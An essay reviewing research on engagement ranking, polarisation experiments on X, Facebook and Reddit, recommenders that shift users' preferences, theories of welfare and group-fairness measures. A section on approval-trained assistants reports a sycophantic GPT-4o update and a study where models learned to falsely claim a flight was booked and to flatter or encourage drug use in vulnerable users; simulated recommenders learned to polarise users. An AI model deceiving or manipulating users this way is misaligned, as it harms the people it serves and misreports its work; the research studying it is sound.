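How people use a feed is evidence of their revealed preferences, but to learn their stated preferences, researchers have to ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

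The comparison controls for whom people follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both sets of tweets will reflect that, so any remaining difference comes from the algorithm. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely tweets in the chronological set vary. If anger followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 SD would move a tweet from the middle of the chronological set to about the 68th percentile.

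| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 SD |

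For political tweets, the difference in the author's anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm also chose tweets that made readers slightly happier, so it seems to have favoured emotion in general, and anger most. Overall, people liked its choices a little more than a plain list of recent tweets, but they liked its political choices less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the feed showed the ten tweets with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who ask for a calmer feed may partly be asking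 for one without criticism of their own side, and whether a platform should provide that is a separate question.

This drawback may not be inherent in asking people what they want to see. The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

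The audit is good evidence about what the algorithm selected, especially because the language model GPT-4 gave the tweets similar ratings. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, since people reported how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

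Experiments can test for effects that last longer. Many measure affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of rival parties. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, list the main changes:

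- replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed
- limiting reshares
- showing fewer posts from politically like-minded sources
- removing political adverts

None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) suggests one reason for the lack of effects. Turning an algorithm off may do little if it has already changed whom people follow. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, then also follows 10 political activists whom the algorithm introduced. If every account posts equally often, a sixth of that person's chronological feed will still come from those activists after the algorithm is switched off.

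To test this, the researchers needed people who were not already using the algorithm. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological feed. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Views of Ukraine's president became 7.4 percentage points more negative. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed,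 switching it off changed none of these views.

The accounts people followed showed the same asymmetry. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

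Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent and cut the share from news outlets from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, while the share of liberal posts barely changed.

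Neither switch changed affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being. The comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is less secure than the effect of each switch, because people were not randomly assigned to the feed they started on. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm in ways that no survey measured. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

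### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed removes all the effects of ranking at once, good and bad. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a narrower change. The study's browser extension used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

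The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The first three days provided a baseline. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. The estimates were imprecise (about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming), but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size, which makes a fluke less likely. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

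While people were using the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither change had a detectable effect on emotions in the end-of-study survey. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly either, though a larger trial might have detected a small change.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

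Piccardi and colleagues' participants had new feeds for only a week, on one platform. Stray and colleagues ran a larger test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two rankings themselves and three through a competition among researchers:

- *Uprank Bridging* moves up posts and comments that software rates highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
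- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moves down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value.
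- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

These rankings need proxies just as engagement ranking does. The researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" after finding that it mostly measured how long a comment was. *Diverse Approval* asks a model to rate each post from 1 to 5 for an average Democrat and an average Republican, and scores the post by the lower rating so that one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other side's dislike. A post rated 5 and 2 has a higher average than one rated 3 and 3, but ranks below it because it scores 2 instead of 3. Nobody systematically checked the ratings against what real Democrats and Republicans thought.

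More than 17,000 people installed the browser extension, and the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 of them to keep the platforms' own rankings and the rest to one of the five alternatives. Participants took surveys when they joined, just before the November election, and just before the January inauguration. By the last survey, most had used the new rankings for three to four months.

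The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the platforms' own. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the ranking had no effect. A negative number in the experience column means people reported worse experiences.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
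| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The 0.027 SD fall in polarisation is very small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th on a bell curve. The gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth, though this also reflects how slowly the gap has grown.

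The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many tests, one may well pass the 5 per cent threshold by luck. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The evidence that people had worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell.

The experience index combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, and that people may dislike posts that contradict their expectations or miss the posts that the new ones replaced. They detected no effect on well-being, empathy for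 the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

The effects on time were small in absolute terms but larger as percentages, because people averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit in the browsers where the extension worked. Time spent fell by about 7 per cent on Facebook, rose by about 11 per cent on X and fell by about 11 per cent on Reddit. Total time across the three fell by 11 seconds a day, which could be chance. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". That fits the result for X, but Facebook's managers might see a 7 per cent fall as a sacrifice.

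*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, acknowledges that nobody knows why X differed. The rise suggests that X's ranking was not keeping people on the site for as long as it could have. If so, X could have made its feed less hostile and increased viewing at the same time. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks the most promising of the five, with one of the larger falls in polarisation and no significant decline in experience, although the trial was too small to establish that it beats the others. Members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network.

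### Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments changed different things, from different starting points, and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility between parties | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithm off | Up to three months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
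| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | No detectable effect | More conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up | One week | About 2 degrees less or more towards the other party | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Three to four months by the last survey | Gap about 1.5 degrees smaller | No change in support for violence |

The results of the two experiments that turned an algorithm off agree. The experiments that changed hostility between parties selected posts by their content, whereas a chronological feed selects them by time. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts that the algorithm would have promoted, but it also removes some friendly ones and keeps every recent post from the angry accounts a person already follows.

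The choice of outcome explains another difference. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, which may change more readily, but none in party loyalty or affective polarisation, which tend to be more fixed. If they had measured only polarisation, they would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect.

Duration is a less convincing explanation, because the shortest experiment found the largest effect on feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the new feed ended, so they can't tell whether the effect would have grown or faded. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, so the new feed had more hostile posts to take away.

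All these trials change what some people read while everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking, a limitation that more participants would not fix. Suppose the Polish party whose posts went from 50 to 80 per cent negative publishes ten posts a day, and each follower sees four, all of them negative under the engagement ranking. A trial that gives a few followers a chronological feed would show them 3.2 negative posts on average, because the party is still writing for the engagement ranking, so the trial would measure a difference of 0.8 posts. But if the platform had never adopted that ranking, only half the party's posts would be negative, and followers would see two on average. The full effect is therefore two posts, and the trial misses 60 per cent of it.

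Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopts them, partly for this reason and partly because their extension could not change feeds on phones. That is plausible but unproven. Writers might also learn to score well with the software without becoming more constructive, which would shrink the benefit.

### Is the target to blame?

The evidence is strong that an engagement target changes what people see. The Twitter audit and the recordings of X feeds both showed large differences from chronological order, and Facebook reduced false and disturbing content by changing parts of its formula. Piccardi and colleagues' results are good evidence that hostile posts make people feel slightly colder towards the other party, at least for a few days.

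It is less certain that hostile posts rise to the top because the algorithm maximises engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If so, ranking by engagement might promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. Milli and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. An angry tweet need not be hostile in Piccardi and colleagues' sense, so both findings could be right.

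The conservative shift on X is even harder to attribute to the algorithm's target. Conservative posts may have attracted more replies and reposts, or the company may have favoured them in some other way. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before Musk bought the company. His politics are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the study does not show that engagement explains the shift. The more general worry is that a ranking can change people's political opinions without their noticing; a move to the right is not a harm in itself.

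None of these experiments supports the strongest charge against engagement ranking, that it is the main cause of political division or makes users unhappy. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to Hagey and Horwitz that some American divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is true, so feeds can't be the only cause of those divisions, but they could still have made them worse.

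To measure the whole effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities chosen at random, so that politicians and publishers there had a reason to write differently. Facebook has given less weight to chains of reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But it did not choose those countries at random, so comparing them with others could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the conflicts there.

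## If a system changes what people want, which preferences should it serve?

Ranking by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want, but this inference can be wrong even between friends. A host sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how people can spend hours on a website and regret it, even if the company only wants its users to be happy.

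### Impulsive and reflective selves

In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is an item's average value to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
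- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, the person can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. So:

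items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table uses invented figures, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit, but one also doubles its value while the other reduces it to zero. A company that measures only length can't tell them apart. If the content became any more moreish, visits would have negative value and the reflective self would stop making them. Engagement would therefore climb steadily and then collapse, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only p, the level that maximises engagement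 always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v were 2 + p, the value of a visit would rise from 10 to 14.7 as p went from 0 to 0.68, then fall to zero at about p = 0.95. To find out whether more moreish content would raise or lower the value of a visit, a company needs evidence from outside the visit, such as people's answers when asked what they want to see, which the Twitter audit collected.

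The model explains regret without attributing it to anyone's greed. But it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for someone who regrets eating crisps, but less so for someone who has learned to be ashamed of every hour of leisure. The model also assumes that people's tastes stay the same however long they use the site.

### When changing the user pays

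Suppose a video app earns a point for every click and shows one video per session. Nadia clicks on 40 per cent of the cookery videos it shows her. If it showed her celebrity feuds instead, she would click on only 30 per cent of them for the first ten sessions. After that, she would have acquired a taste for them and would click on 70 per cent.

Over ten sessions, cookery gets 4 clicks and feuds get 3. Feuds pull ahead at the 14th session, and over 30 sessions they get 17 clicks to cookery's 12. If the app ran indefinitely and discounted later clicks, feuds would score higher at any discount factor above about 0.87. The app can favour feuds without anyone at the company wanting Nadia to change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences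 and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do better by changing the person.

An obvious remedy, making the system plan less far ahead, can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait earns clicks today and makes people distrust the site later, but a short-term target includes only the clicks. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

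Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether programs meant to ignore the future would still learn to give up reward now for more later. In one test, cooperating lowered a program's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by one point at the next step. A program that counts only the current reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training almost none did.

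The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often cooperated. Each still learned from its current reward, but selection between copies favoured those that had happened to invest.

In a toy news recommender, where showing a topic made readers more interested in it, the same method improved the predictions faster and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Rotating the copies between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, largely fixed the problem in the simple test but not in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that readers' interests would change, but they found that the choice of training method can strengthen the effect even when the target stays the same.

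### Recommenders that learn to change simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a recommender 30 turns with each simulated user. At each turn, it chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

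The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of its turns to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. After that it showed articles from the user's own side, which got more clicks. It did not do this to centrists, because it could not usefully change their preferences.

A much simpler recommender chose sources at random for ten turns, then stuck with whichever had done best, and earned similar rewards. Polarising people therefore brought little extra engagement, yet repeated training runs produced a policy that did so.

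In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored the same recommendations by different versions of a simulated user's preferences. They used the preferences the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed by looking at random recommendations. This last version was a stand-in for how tastes change naturally.

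| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scores best on the measure companies usually record and worst on the other two. The penalty cut current engagement by about 30 per cent but kept users much closer to what they had originally wanted, or would have wanted anyway. The researchers made users with some tastes easier to predict so that the recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' tastes. The baseline for what users would have wanted anyway is also rough, because people don't develop their tastes by looking at random posts.

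### The same clicks in a classroom

Omar is 12 and uses a reading app at school. He opens 40 per cent of the comics it offers. If it offers him novels instead, he opens 30 per cent of them for the first ten sessions and 70 per cent after that. His record is identical to Nadia's, but most people would be pleased for Omar and uneasy about Nadia.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point with other examples. Two changes in preference can be mathematically identical, yet the story behind each can lead us to approve of one and object to the other. A rule based only on clicks can't distinguish between them. The table shows the results of judging all 30 sessions by the preferences Nadia or Omar has at different times.

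| Preferences used as the standard | Leave them alone | Change them |
|---|---|---|
| Those they start with | 12 | 9 |
| Those they have at each session | 12 | 17 |
| Those they end up with | 12 | 21 |

A system that serves people's starting preferences protects Nadia and keeps Omar on comics. Starting preferences would also be a poor guide for a therapist, because a patient may at first endorse the habits of thought that cause the trouble. Serving them doesn't always prevent change, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet although it won't make him happy. If an assistant serves this ambition, he becomes a poet and comes to hate being one.

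If we judge by final preferences, both changes count as good, and so does almost anything else that leaves people content. The change comes out ahead even over ten sessions, by 7 to 4, because we are scoring the early sessions by a taste that Nadia and Omar had not yet acquired.

A more cautious standard allows a change only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might have. This rules out the video app, but also the reading app, because Omar would rate the change at 9 and comics at 12 under his starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either rewards influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

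### Are satisfied preferences what matter?

These standards all assume that people are better off when they get what they want, at one time or another. Philosophers call this a desire theory of welfare. Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and objective-list theories, which hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

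In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit attacked the simplest desire theory, which holds that your life goes better the more of your desires are satisfied. He imagined someone injecting you with an addictive drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, of which you will always have a free supply. The theory implies that the injection makes your life better, which hardly anyone would accept. This is a serious problem for any target that counts clicks the system itself has made people want to give.

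Parfit suggested counting only preferences about how one's life goes as a whole. You can prefer a life without the drug to a life of satisfied cravings, and Nadia can prefer to be someone who cooks. This answers the drug example well, but it helps less when the system has changed those larger preferences too, as may happen if Omar comes to think of himself as a reader.

A system could also try to serve what people would want if they knew more, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some facts can be learned only by going through the change. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like, and having the child may alter what they care about. Paul compares the choice to deciding whether to become a vampire when all your vampire friends recommend it. Asking parents doesn't resolve this, because they judge with the preferences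 that parenthood gave them.

The objection is weaker for small changes, since Omar can read a chapter and get a fair idea of what novels are like. The objection is stronger for an app that people use every day for years, because nobody can show them beforehand who they will become.

### Wanting less because less is available

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable as the model for what he called adaptive preferences. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it can't have them, so its contentment is no evidence that it is better off without them. Elster distinguished this from learning, where someone tries both options and comes to prefer one.

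To apply this distinction to Nadia, the app could offer her cookery and feuds side by side for a while. If she returns to cookery, her taste for feuds depended on the app withholding cookery. If she stays with feuds, that is some evidence that she really prefers them, although a compulsive habit would produce the same result.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a village in southern India without a reliable supply of clean water, who apparently felt no anger about it. After a government awareness programme, they began to demand better conditions. A target based on satisfaction would have counted the programme as a failure, at least at first.

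Nussbaum's answer is a list of capabilities that a government should secure for everyone, including bodily health, the use of imagination and thought, and some control over one's surroundings. People remain free not to use them, so someone with enough to eat may still choose to fast. The list gives a good reason for teaching Omar to enjoy novels, since doing so widens what he can do. It gives much less guidance on choosing between cookery and feuds. Nussbaum also meant the list for governments, which citizens can argue with and vote out. A private company that applied its own list to millions of people would need some comparable check.

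### Weighing one self against another

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, from 2019, treats the person you are now and the people you were and will be as something like a group, and takes a weighted average of how well each thinks things go. We can apply a simplified version to the table. Let w be the weight on starting preferences and 1 − w the weight on final ones. Leaving Nadia alone scores 12 either way, and changing her scores

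9w + 21(1 − w) = 21 − 12w

The change is better whenever w is below 0.75, so Nadia's starting preferences need at least three-quarters of the weight to protect her. The calculation makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it, because Pettigrew doesn't think rationality dictates a single set of weights. The calculation also assumes that a click reflects the same amount of value for each self. If the later Nadia clicks more only because she clicks more readily, 21 overstates how much she values the feuds.

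Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves and have to live with the result. When an app chooses for its users, the company that sets w makes money from their clicks.

### How the change came about

Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. This suggests a different standard, which considers how a preference changed as well as the result. Under that standard, it matters whether Nadia knew the app was trying to change her taste, whether she could easily have stopped it, and whether she would still approve after learning how it was done.

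Such questions can distinguish the two cases. Omar's teacher can explain why the class is reading novels, and his parents can object, but nobody told Nadia anything. If she had asked the app to get her interested in celebrity gossip so that she could join in at work, the same ten sessions would have been a service to her.

Education is still a hard case, because much of it works through praise, habit and marks, and a six-year-old can't consent to becoming literate. It seems justified partly by the value of the result and partly because a good education leaves pupils more able to question what they were taught. Pupils' later approval isn't enough to justify it, since successful indoctrination produces approval too. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate.

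Even so, the process standard handles the cases of Nadia and Omar better than any score in the table. It is hard to apply, though, because click records contain almost nothing about what people knew or could have refused. It therefore works better as a constraint on a system than as a target to maximise. For instance, a company could forbid its recommender to give up immediate clicks to change a user's tastes unless the user has asked for that change.

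### Do real recommenders change preferences?

The researchers who built the simulations decided how their users would change, so experiments with real people are much better evidence of whether recommendations change what people want. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Some participants got sets in which three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while others got sets split evenly between the two sides. The fourth experiment tested for a "rabbit hole" effect by assigning people sequences of videos that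 either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely affected their political attitudes. This is strong evidence against the claim that a session of one-sided recommendations radicalises people in large numbers.

The study by Liu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about slow changes, because participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes. An experiment that showed Nadia a single session of feuds would also have found very little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people. The seven-week experiment on X did find a shift in some opinions, and people kept following the activists whom the algorithm had introduced. That experiment could not establish whether X's algorithm promoted those posts because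 changing people's views would increase its reward.

Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describes a large field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and the effects persisted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo's explanation is that the campaign exposed people to content the recommender would not normally have tried on them, that they responded eagerly, and that the recommender learned from their responses to show them more of it.

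If that is right, the demand already existed, and the campaign changed the recommender more than it changed the viewers. The result also fits the crisps example, since many of those viewers may have wanted to sleep rather than keep watching. But we can't tell from usage figures whether a system discovered a taste or created it. Real recommenders may therefore behave like the simulated ones, but nobody has clearly observed one doing so.

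### Assistants trained on approval

Unlike a video app, which can only choose what to show, a chat assistant writes its answer for the person who will judge it. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to using final preferences as the standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery or persuasion has already affected them.

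In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had begun to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

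In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The automatic evaluations were mostly positive, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the company's own account, and because several changes were launched together, it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

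Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of approval by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. They began with a model that had already been through safety training. It learned to tell users that a flight was booked when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, when users wanted encouragement. Its agreement with users' political views, already high, became more extreme.

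In most of these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. So in the therapy conversations the researchers made only 2 per cent of users gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their descriptions and encouraged only them.

An invented example shows why a company might miss this. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are vulnerable. The others approve of 70 per cent of its answers. If the assistant starts telling the vulnerable users what they want to hear, and their approval rises from 30 to 90 per cent, the company sees overall approval improve slightly, from 69.2 to 70.4 per cent. If the company reads 50 conversations from randomly chosen users, there is more than a one in three chance that none of them involves a vulnerable person.

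Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the flight-booking test, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

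The simulated ratings are the study's main limitation, because nobody knows how many real people reward an assistant for harmful advice, or how consistently. The researchers argue that a few such people would be enough, and the 2 per cent result supports this, though only in simulation. They also trained over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

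Paid raters are harder to exploit than users, according to Williams and colleagues, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer. A rater who doesn't know the user can still see that an assistant shouldn't encourage someone to take drugs, but can't tell whether Nadia would rather be watching cookery.

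## Do fair decisions today leave groups better off later?

Decisions change people's circumstances as well as their tastes. A loan can build or ruin a borrower's credit record, so a rule that treats two groups equally today may leave one worse off next year. There is also more than one way to treat groups equally.

### Measures of group fairness

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Researchers usually compare its treatment of two groups in one of these ways:

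- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: the tool flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the tool wrongly flags the same share of those who won't reoffend in each group, and misses the same share of those who will. A looser version, equality of opportunity, looks only at people who deserve the good decision, such as borrowers who would repay.
- Calibration: a given risk score means the same thing in both groups. For a yes-or-no flag, the equivalent is predictive parity, which requires that the same proportion of flagged people in each group go on to reoffend.

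*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) describes a dispute involving two of these measures over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that low-risk Black defendants were more likely than low-risk white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be correct, because ProPublica was comparing error rates and Northpointe was defending predictive parity.

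*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a tool can't satisfy both measures, except in special cases, when the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). Alexandra Chouldechova, working separately, also proved this. The invented figures below are for 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive parity | Group B, equal error rates |
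|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of others flagged | 20% | 5% | 20% |
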